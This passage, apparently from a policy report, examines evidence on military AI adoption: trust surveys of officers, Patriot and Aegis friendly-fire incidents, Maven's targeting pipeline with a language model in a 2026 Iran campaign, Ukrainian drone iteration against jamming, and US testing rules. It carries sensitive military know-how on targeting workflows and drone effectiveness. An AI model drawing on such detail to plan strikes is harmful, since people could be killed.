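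The same paper reports "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, in about 44 per cent of cases for the cadets and 45 per cent for the civilians. This more pessimistic result deserves less weight. The 516 cases counted for the cadets are about as many as all their easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with them. Cadets got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, so correct advice would usually have matched their first answer. Keeping that answer is not a rejection of the advice, so the true rate of aversion is probably far lower.

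### What senior officers want from a system

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of people much closer to decisions about adoption, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where the services educate many of their future generals and admirals. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, used a conjoint experiment, which shows people a series of imaginary products with randomly mixed features and uses their ratings to work out how much each feature counts.

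Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war against an equal opponent. The scenarios varied nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, and which other country had adopted it. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The main effects were:

| Change in the scenario | Change in trust |
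|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties instead of the lowest (0–2) | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Casualties affected officers' trust far more than any other feature. Oversight mattered about as much as autonomy, and officers trusted systems under American regulation and those under international rules almost equally. Some features also reinforced one another. Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes, and one officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from any such system with no human to hold accountable. Testers would need 59 trials without an error to show that level of accuracy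 with 95 percent confidence, and they would have to repeat them for each set of conditions where the officer meant to use the system.

Testing was not among the nine features, so the survey can't show directly whether testing builds trust. Its results do suggest that officers would learn little from a statement that a system had passed, and would want to see its rate of false identifications, its likely effect on civilians, and the limits on what it can do without a person.

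Officers did not trust a technology more when China or Russia had also adopted it, though the idea of a race may persuade a government to buy a system sooner. One officer worried that if China had the system, it might also have found ways to counter it.

The sample was small. *Trust but Verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute summary of the survey by Lushenko, reports nearly 100 usable responses, which produced over 800 ratings, and says the sample doesn't represent the US military as a whole. The scenarios describe a technology that military forces use in battle, so the results are better evidence about fielding it than about the strategic decisions that the later article applies them to, such as whether to escalate a crisis.

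Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The students trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, especially when these contributed most to the mission. If that attitude lasts into their careers, a testing standard may have to limit junior officers' use of inaccurate systems as well as reassure their superiors.

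### Support without trust

An officer can distrust a system and still approve its use. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports another survey at the two war colleges, conducted in October 2023. Each officer received one of five descriptions of a military AI. Four specified whether it made tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine supervised it. The fifth, a baseline, left these details out.

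Trust was 18.8 per cent below the baseline when a machine supervised strategic decisions, and 10.5 per cent below it when a human did. Officers supported adopting AI for tactical decisions under machine supervision significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers feel obliged to accept a way of fighting that their services have already built into their plans. He says in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust".

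Senior officers can order a system into service whatever they or their troops think of it, which weakens the claim that an untrusted system goes unused. But adoption still depends on what people do with the system once it is fielded. DARPA's test pilots, for instance, kept switching off the dogfighting AI. An analyst with less freedom to refuse might open the software every day, as ordered, and then redo its work by hand. That would waste the analyst's time, but Pentagon usage figures would still show the analyst as an adopter.

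### Israeli personnel and a copy of a real targeting aid

The largest study of military personnel comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of an AI system that helps choose targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes. Some received their information from the AI and others from human intelligence officers.

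Participants in one study were more willing to strike on a human's information than on an AI's, particularly when many civilians might be harmed. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that this gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He warns against relying too much on a single study, but this one is strong evidence against the common assumption that officers will approve whatever a machine suggests.

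This reluctance makes commanders miss useful warnings and targets if the AI is as accurate as the human officers, but it is warranted if the AI is less accurate. Participants' willingness to approve a strike doesn't show which is the case, because they can confidently approve a bad one.

The effect of added detail suggests that showing users the evidence behind each recommendation could also increase reliance. Unlike a certificate, this evidence helps users judge the case in front of them as well as the system in general. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. Testers would therefore need to check whether an explanation helps users reject wrong recommendations, not only whether it makes them accept more recommendations.

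The results also seem at odds with reports from Gaza. A reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the study, quotes the paper's reference to reports that operators there approved suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. The reader wondered whether participants had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think the reports were probably wrong about the approval time, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a naturally cautious operator could still approve doubtful targets because the rules allowed it, and experiments on individuals would not detect that problem.

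There is little comparable research on the Chinese side. Horowitz and Kahn's sample included about 1,000 Chinese city-dwellers, but their main results combine all nine countries, and the views of urban civilians are a poor guide to those of PLA officers. Chinese military writers do worry about whether troops will trust AI, which is a reason to expect the same problem there, but their concern doesn't show how large the problem is.

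### What a twelve-minute task leaves out

These studies are good at isolating causes. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random who heard about testing, so they can be confident that the statement itself changed people's answers, which combat records could not show. But the participants had little to lose, since a cadet who misidentified a drawing of an aircraft could not get anyone killed. Lushenko acknowledges that his scenarios left out the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

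It isn't clear whether stress would make people rely more or less on a system's advice. In the aircraft task, people relied on advice more when the task was difficult and time was short. But the crew of the *Vincennes*, under far greater stress, overruled a system that was right.

The aircraft task also omits an important kind of automation bias, in which an operator fails to act because no alert came, rather than following a wrong alert. This error is likely when a system watches for threats and people gradually stop watching for themselves. Kahn and colleagues could not measure it because their participants always answered before they received any advice. None of these studies followed anyone for months, so they can't show how trust changes when a system makes a serious mistake after a long run of good recommendations.

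### Whether soldiers come to trust tools by using them

The lack of evidence on how trust changes over time matters because supporters of early fielding can reasonably argue that trust comes from use. Soldiers trust a rifle because they have fired it, and few have read its test report. Maven's users in Somalia and in the 18th Airborne Corps seem to have learned to trust it the same way. The statement about testing that Horowitz and Kahn gave civilians was a weak alternative, changing their responses by less than two percentage points.

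Using a technology can also lead people to trust it more than they should. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, speaking with Lushenko and colleagues, distinguishes two things that may happen as people grow up with a technology. They may come to understand it and drop their unfounded fears, or they may stop noticing dangers they were right to fear. Trust would appear to rise in either case. Horowitz and Kahn's data add to the concern, because people with moderate experience of AI relied on it most. If individuals follow the same pattern as they learn, rapid fielding to a whole force would put many soldiers near peak reliance at the same time. This is a guess, however, because the data compare different people at one moment and concern AI in general.

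How much soldiers can learn about a system by using it depends on how often it fails. Suppose an analyst handles ten outputs a day and always finds out which were wrong. If the system errs once in 100 outputs, there is a 95 per cent chance that the analyst will see at least one error within 30 days. If it errs once in 1,000, the chance is only 26 per cent, and under the Pentagon's 30-day rule a new model may arrive before the analyst has seen any. Soldiers can therefore learn about common faults by using a system, but they are less likely to discover rare faults or those that appear only when an enemy causes them. They learn even less in targeting, where they may never find out the right answer.

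A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A demanding test standard could thus increase overreliance by letting through only systems that seldom fail. This doesn't make lower standards better. Suppose one tool errs in 10 per cent of cases and its watchful users catch half the errors, while another errs in 2 per cent and its complacent users catch none. Errors get through in 5 per cent of cases with the first tool and 2 per cent with the second. But if enemy decoys raise the second tool's error rate to 10 per cent and its users still catch none, more errors get through than with the first tool.

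Training could reduce that risk by showing users how the system fails, in exercises that include decoys, missing data and deliberately wrong recommendations. Most of the material for these exercises would come from test results, since testers look for the conditions in which a system breaks down. The rest, including faults the testers had not thought of, would come from early use by a few units. For this kind of training, a certificate matters less than what testers can tell users about where the system fails.

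Early failures are a stronger argument against relying on use alone to build trust. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after it failed, and Lushenko cites work showing that high initial trust in AI declines as users meet its errors. A force that widely fields a poor system may therefore damage the prospects of a better one. Maven recovered from a poor start, but it had a small group of users and someone on hand to help them. To find out whether certification or use builds better trust, researchers would have to give the same tool to similar units, some with detailed test results and some without. They would then need to record over several months how often each unit accepted the tool's wrong answers and rejected its right ones.

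## The combat record of automated and AI systems

Wars provide rougher evidence on the same question. Since at least the 1980s, crews have accepted incorrect outputs from automated weapons and rejected correct ones. The best-documented cases, which official inquiries have explained in detail, involve air-defence systems older than modern machine learning. Engineers wrote the rules for these systems by hand, but the systems still classify what their sensors detect and then recommend or begin an attack.

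### Patriot in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, its software ranks the threats and a person authorises each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* to Safeguard, an early American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and Hawley judged its automatic mode too brittle for those conditions. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. The Army changed this guidance after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast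 for a person to control each step and it believed the automatic mode had worked well against Iraq's Scuds.

Patriot performed well in its main job, stopping ballistic missiles, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of these engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles did any harm. But American Patriot units made 11 engagements in all, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

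The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. This made them broad enough for a descending jet to meet. The battery sent the aircraft a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF query. Its main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about other traffic in the area.

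The crew believed they were firing in self-defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had about a minute to decide according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. A minute might have been long enough to ask a neighbouring battery about the contact. The American investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004), so the procedures themselves were part of the problem.

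After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode, apparently to allow a second look at each target before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare for an attack. Because the software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The standby safeguard had been introduced in the middle of the war, and it failed because the people using it did not fully understand how it interacted with the software.

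### Tests that nobody acted on

Patriot had been in service for 19 years by then, so rushed fielding does not explain these failures. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had revealed the underlying fault, which was that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix this. Crews' training and procedures did not cover it either, and crews learned instead to react quickly and trust the system. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

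The Defense Science Board found the same pattern in IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Patriot's newest interceptor had completed its operational tests before it was sent to war, but DOT&E reported that Patriot had not demonstrated that it could fire the missiles in quick succession, the standard tactic against ballistic missiles. In each case the fault remained despite the testing, so a standard that requires trials, but does not require anyone to fix the faults they reveal or warn users about them, would have changed little.

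The air campaign was so large that even a rare error proved deadly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have reported about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. The actual rate of shootdowns was about one per 20,000 sorties. Trials could reveal the fault but could not show that it was rare enough to be safe. By the rule of three, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights without an error to rule out a rate above one in 20,000, which is more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign.

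The shootings made the military less willing to let Patriot act alone. The first sign was the standby order, which could have delayed the response to a real missile by valuable seconds. The Defense Science Board then recommended giving operators more control, supported by new displays, software and training. By December 2004 the U.S. Army was reporting changes to hardware, software and tactics. But a 2006 trial of software meant to fix the 2003 problems again produced simulated shootings of friendly aircraft, which Hawley found "still all-too-frequent". Because the soldiers were poorly trained, the trial was also a weak test of how well the new software could work. The request to release the software nevertheless included little about these problems.

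Patriot gave the coalition an advantage against ballistic missiles, but distrust after the friendly-fire shootdowns reduced that advantage. The Army has kept using it, and other countries still want it. A system can survive a serious failure if it is the only one that does an essential job. This is less likely to be true of an AI tool that helps analysts do something they can already do by hand.

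### Aegis and its human controllers

The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, which can also find, track and fire on targets by itself. The CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two because their technology is so similar and the services manage it so differently.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | A single mode | Separate functions for sending IFF queries, labelling contacts and removing false ones, which crews can turn on individually |
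| Automatic firing | The default in the Army's 2002 guidance | Available, but Navy training and doctrine favour human decisions |
| What crews learned | Quick reactions and trust in the system | Several sailors work on each identification, and a 1991 manual warns that IFF may be faulty |

The study concludes that the Army's policies created a bias towards the machine, while the Navy's created a bias towards the human. In some of the Patriot incidents a person had approved the launch, so keeping a human in the process did not prevent automation bias. The study also quotes a later researcher's view that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

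In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes*, a US Navy cruiser equipped with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the software worked correctly and that the people were at fault. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, disputes this division of blame. It argues that software can meet its specification and still fail its users, and traces the accident to weak contact between developers and sailors during the system's design.

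The Navy's manual had its own weakness in telling crews to assume that a contact was hostile if it did not answer an IFF query and time was short. Similar reasoning led a Patriot battery to fire on the Tornado, although the Navy expected people to do the reasoning.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and its two crew members ejected safely. The ship had the latest version of the Aegis combat system, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share what they detect, had been failing for weeks. Link 16 had also been down for about three hours that evening. The crew wrongly believed that both systems were working and that all friendly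 aircraft had landed. They labelled two returning jets as unknown, took them for Houthi missiles and fired at both. The missile fired at the second jet passed just behind it. The officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not give an order to stop firing until nearly five minutes after the first report of the mistake.

The *Gettysburg* and the aircraft carrier it was protecting had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. One official told investigators that during joint training there had been no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy puts more weight on this lack of joint training, and on sailors' failure to challenge a wrong decision, than on equipment. As in 2003, the forces involved knew that IFF was unreliable, but their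 crews were not prepared for it to fail.

These cases show that moving decisions from software to people does not remove the need for testing. Testers have to examine the crew, data links and software together, including when some equipment is broken. The cases cannot show whether Patriot or Aegis is safer, because there is no comparable count of how many aircraft each system identified correctly.

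Friendly fire has continued to bring down American aircraft in the war with Iran. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service count of three F-15Es lost this way over Kuwait. *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (CBS News, 2026) attributes the incident over Kuwait to Kuwaiti forces. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, also blamed friendly fire for the loss of an F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026, according to *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (Aviation Week, 2026). None of these losses is evidence about automation without details of which weapon fired and how its crew identified the target.

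### When a slow update costs lives

Military caution about new software can also kill. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The system's clock had a small error that grew the longer the computer ran. After about 100 hours it was wrong by a third of a second, during which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre, so the radar looked in the wrong place. Specialists already knew of the fault and had written a correction, but *Machine Failing* reports that they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

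Running the system continuously for several days in a test, or talking with the soldiers who used it, would have revealed the danger, and delivering the correction sooner would have removed it. *Machine Failing* argues more broadly that military software projects usually let users try a product only near the end, when developers can find a bad design but can seldom afford to change it. Hawley recalled that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

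The study contrasts these cases with software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops its products in short cycles with users. Its software helped the military manage the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and the study credits this approach with reducing the risk of accidents. This is a single success in an airlift rather than in battle, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that early use by a small group can make a system safer if developers can change it afterwards.

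### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is a much newer kind of targeting aid, and the 2026 campaign against Iran was its largest known use. It works in roughly the following order:

1. The system collects satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a shared map.
2. Recognition models mark objects that might be military targets.
3. A language model, Claude in this campaign, helps to turn the material into a ranked list of targets with coordinates.
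4. Staff check whether each target is real and lawful, then match it to an available aircraft or missile.
5. A commander approves the strike, and analysts later look for evidence of what it hit.

The roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and the 13,000 strikes in 38 days are good evidence that Maven can handle a heavy workload. Kane and Chaudhry put the early pace at more than twice that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures are weaker evidence of whether Maven helped the United States achieve more.

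Maven's effect on the pace of strikes is hard to measure, partly because nobody can observe the same campaign without it. Planners can list fixed targets, such as air bases, years before a war, and the pace also depends on how many aircraft and weapons are available. To show that Maven gives an advantage, the Pentagon would need to compare similar headquarters with and without it, counting how many important targets each found, how many it got wrong and how many weapons it used.

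Speed also reduces the time available for checking. Suppose ten reviewers are on duty around the clock and each target needs one reviewer. At 1,000 targets a day, they have about 14 minutes for each. At 5,000 a day, the pace that Maven has reportedly reached, they have less than three. A reviewer with three minutes may be able to confirm that a building is at the stated coordinates but not find out who has moved into it since the last photograph. Adding reviewers would solve this, but it would undo some of the reduction in staff for which the Army valued Maven.

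The published totals cover targets and strikes but not mistakes. If 1 per cent of the strikes hit wrongly identified targets, that would be 130 strikes. Such mistakes may stay hidden for a long time because analysts often see only a damaged building from above. It may also be hard to tell whether an old photograph, a model's error or a hurried reviewer caused them. A fast system can therefore appear more accurate than it is, because its users move on to the next target before learning whether the last one was correctly identified.

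Parts of Maven had been tested substantially. Troops had used earlier versions for just over eight years, and the 18th Airborne Corps had improved the system through repeated exercises. But this experience mostly concerned recognition models and how staff organised their work. Claude was added more recently and belonged to a class of models that the Pentagon's test manual left out.

Maven's early start gave the United States staff who already knew how to work with the system when the war began. That advantage came from years of practice, so it does not show that adding each new model within 30 days would bring another advantage. The Pentagon also came to depend on a single supplier. After a dispute over the limits that Anthropic wanted to place on Claude's use, the Pentagon cleared seven more companies for its most secret networks. Staff can apply much of their experience to another company's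 model, but they cannot use evidence about Claude's errors to determine where the replacement fails.

### Ukraine's tests at the front

The best argument for fielding systems quickly comes from Ukraine, where cheap drones became one of the main weapons of the war with Russia. Many carry a camera and an explosive charge, and a pilot steers them to the target. When Russian troops jam the radio link, Ukrainian pilots report which frequencies no longer work, and engineers change the radios or software. The new version can reach the front within weeks, or sometimes days.

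The Ukrainian government has built institutions around this cycle. Brave1, its defence technology agency, connects developers with military units and since 2025 has invited foreign companies to submit products for testing in combat. Units also earn points for strikes they can confirm on video, and exchange the points for equipment of their choice. Soldiers can therefore reject a bad drone by ordering a different one, and officials get a record of what hits its target. However, rewarding visible strikes may undervalue drones that jam, scout or carry supplies.

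An enemy that adapts can quickly make old test results useless. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when it first reached Ukraine. Six weeks later, Russian jamming had cut this to 6 per cent. Excalibur was a mature weapon that had passed the Pentagon's tests, but the results still applied only to an enemy that did not jam it.

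American drones had similar trouble. Skydio, a leading US maker, sent drones to Ukraine that Russian jamming soon defeated. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that they had not been very successful at the front. The company then designed a new model with advice from Ukrainian users. Many more trials in the United States might not have taught Skydio what it learned in Ukraine, unless its testers had been able to reproduce Russian jamming.

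A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to skip a trial. Suppose each new version starts with a hit rate of 70 per cent, which falls by the same proportion every day and reaches 6 per cent after six weeks, as Excalibur's did. A force that introduces an effective update every two weeks has an average hit rate of 48 per cent. If it adds two weeks of testing to each update, the average falls to 34 per cent. The extra testing is worthwhile only if more than about 28 per cent of the untested updates would have been useless. When the enemy adapts this fast, it is reasonable to accept a modest rate of failure in order to field updates sooner.

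This calculation applies to updates of a weapon that the enemy is already fighting. The case for skipping tests before a weapon's first use is weaker, because the enemy usually starts to develop a countermeasure only after seeing it. Two more weeks of secret trials delay both the weapon's benefit and its decline. They may even prolong the benefit if they let the force introduce the weapon in large numbers at once rather than a few at a time.

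High failure rates are tolerable in first-person-view drones because the drones are cheap. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, and that drones caused roughly two-thirds of Russia's equipment losses. If a drone costs $500 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $2,500, far less than a tank. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for an air-defence missile that costs millions of dollars or protects a city.

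Some drones now have AI software that locks on to a target during the last part of the flight, so jamming no longer makes them miss. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80. A unit that once needed five to ten drones for each hit would need fewer than two. The pilot usually still chooses the target, which limits the harm a recognition error can do. A drone that chose its own target would remove that check, and the number of hits would no longer be an adequate measure of whether it worked.

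Ukrainian soldiers test their systems constantly against a real enemy, get results quickly and stop using what fails, so Ukraine's experience does not show that testing is unnecessary. These conditions are closer to DOT&E's idea of realistic testing than those of many peacetime trials. This testing gave Ukraine a clear advantage, although never for long. In 2024 Russia began large-scale use of drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect, and Ukraine soon produced its own.

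The United States can copy some of this, such as the close contact between pilots and engineers, but not the daily contact with an enemy. When a peacetime force fields untested software, its users report problems with menus and batteries, but it does not learn how the software performs under Chinese jamming. It needs more elaborate trials because it lacks the information that Ukraine gets from combat.

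### Replicator and the drone boats

The Pentagon tried to match Ukraine's speed through a programme called Replicator. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds, according to press reports. Some of the chosen systems were too expensive or too slow to build, and some were unreliable. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers.

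Drone boat trials in 2025 showed how difficult that last problem was. Reuters reported that one boat stalled during a Navy test off California because of a software fault. While officials were working on it, another boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats were made by two American companies, Saronic and BlackSea. In an earlier test, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the accidents to human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software that directed them.

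The Pentagon then paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. The company said it stood behind its product's safety and capability. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported another trial off California, in which more than a dozen boats using software from Anduril, a US defence company, had stopped responding to commands. Sailors had warned that the problems could cost lives. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons and that tests are meant to find them.

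Anduril is partly right. A collision in a trial is much better than one in the Taiwan Strait, and a developer whose tests never fail is probably not testing hard enough. But the argument holds only if the buyer waits for the results before ordering large numbers. BlackSea was already building dozens of boats a month for the Navy, so any design fault would have required fixes across a growing fleet. The accidents also endangered people in a trial that should have been set up to protect them.

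Replicator lost the United States time and some confidence, but not an existing advantage, since the Navy was not using the boats in combat. A shortage of testing was not the only reason for the delay, because factories, prices and incompatible software would have held the programme back under any testing rules. Earlier joint trials of the boats and the control software might have saved time by exposing the communication problem before the makers had built so many boats.

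The Pentagon's later programmes rely more on trials to decide what to buy. In late 2025 it launched Drone Dominance, a programme to buy about $1 billion of small attack drones. Military operators fly the competing models, and companies win orders according to the results. A testing standard that works as a contest need not slow adoption, because the buyer has to choose between the companies anyway. But drones that win on an American range may still fail against an enemy that jams them in unexpected ways.

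The department set a deadline of July 2026 for the first demonstrations of its seven pace-setting AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status. Removing barriers, including testing rules, was evidently not enough to produce working demonstrations on time.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports his view that in Ukraine no single type of drone mattered as much as a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". The command will have some of the powers of a separate armed service. Its purchasing model has operators and companies work together in short cycles and moves money and decisions closer to front-line units. The services are also creating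 specialist careers in autonomous warfare, which would give the US military more of the organisational capital that Horowitz considers essential to major innovations.

A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operational capability. The team must also discuss new legal powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not act, according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

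The project is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbows helped a smaller army defeat the French. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. The example supports adapting more than it supports being first, because the longbow helped England win a battle, but the French then had almost four decades to respond. The new command will face the same difficulty unless its units can keep changing their drones and tactics and can tell which changes are improvements.

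### Which failures become public

This record is a biased sample of how military AI performs. Friendly fire on a manned aircraft leaves wreckage, and often grieving families or an angry ally, so governments investigate it and publish at least part of what they find. When software misses an enemy vehicle, or an analyst quietly stops using the software, there may be no inquiry. The reported cases therefore probably overstate how often systems shoot at the wrong object relative to how often they miss the right one.

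Secrecy distorts the sample further. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the public version of the *Gettysburg* investigation omits many of its conclusions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, notes that, unlike most federal agencies, the Pentagon does not have to publish a list of its AI uses. The Pentagon's list of more than 200 AI activities is classified. The auditors also found that the Pentagon did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, including those about what testing to require in a contract. Even officials buying a similar system may therefore not know about some failures.

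Militaries hide successes too, since they may not want an enemy to know which of their tools work best. But governments and companies have more reason to release impressive totals, such as the number of strikes on Iran, than error rates. The evidence can show that certain failures happen and how, but not how often they happen or whether systems that went through stricter tests failed less.

Rivals learn from more than what governments publish. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI and can speed up arms races by showing what works. They report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are already exchanging military knowledge. If they are right, China may learn from Russia how to jam a Ukrainian or American drone, and its forces may have countermeasures ready before they meet one. Some of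 what an early user learns in combat may therefore also reach its enemy's allies, who have not had to fight.

A war between the United States and China would differ from all of these cases. Patriot faced nine fairly slow ballistic missiles in 2003, and the force that used Maven could strike thousands of targets in a much weaker country. Ukraine's drones mostly fly short distances over land, whereas American drones in the Pacific might have to cross hundreds of miles of sea and work without contact with their operators. China could also attack the data links that Maven depends on.

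The combat record may support both more human control and more automation. The Defense Science Board wanted more human control of Patriot because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, but it accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. A Chinese attack on American bases could come while friendly aircraft were in the air and involve too many missiles for crews to judge each one in time. Crews would then need to know when to switch between human-controlled and automatic modes, and testers would need to try both modes, and the switch between them, before the war began.

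## US testing rules and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

Proper testing of a system before a war depends partly on the rules that give testers authority and the staff who apply them. In 2025 and 2026, Hegseth cut staff at the office that oversees operational testing and gave a new board the power to waive testing requirements, while committees in Congress tried to write some requirements into law.

The Pentagon's testing changes are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on whether testing slows adoption, but they fall short of one. A natural experiment compares cases changed by events outside the researchers' control with similar cases that were left alone. These changes reached most programmes at about the same time, leaving few unchanged programmes for comparison. The United States also went to war with Iran and bought much better models in the same period, which makes the effect of the testing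 changes hard to separate.

### Directive 3000.09 step by step

Directive 3000.09, the longest-standing American rule on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if it then steers itself to them.

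Under the 2023 version, a new weapon goes through the following steps:

1. The programme office decides which category the weapon belongs to. Semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review. So do some autonomous weapons that an operator supervises, such as those that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects.
2. Before formal development of any other autonomous weapon, three people must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They consider whether the design leaves room for human judgment and whether the plan for testing is sound.
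3. Developers and testers check the hardware and software, including in realistic operational trials.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve the weapon again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They consider the test results, the operators' training and controls, and a legal review.
5. If its algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or likely countermeasures later become substantially different, the weapon needs a new senior review.

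The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, though not the legal one, when there is an urgent military need.

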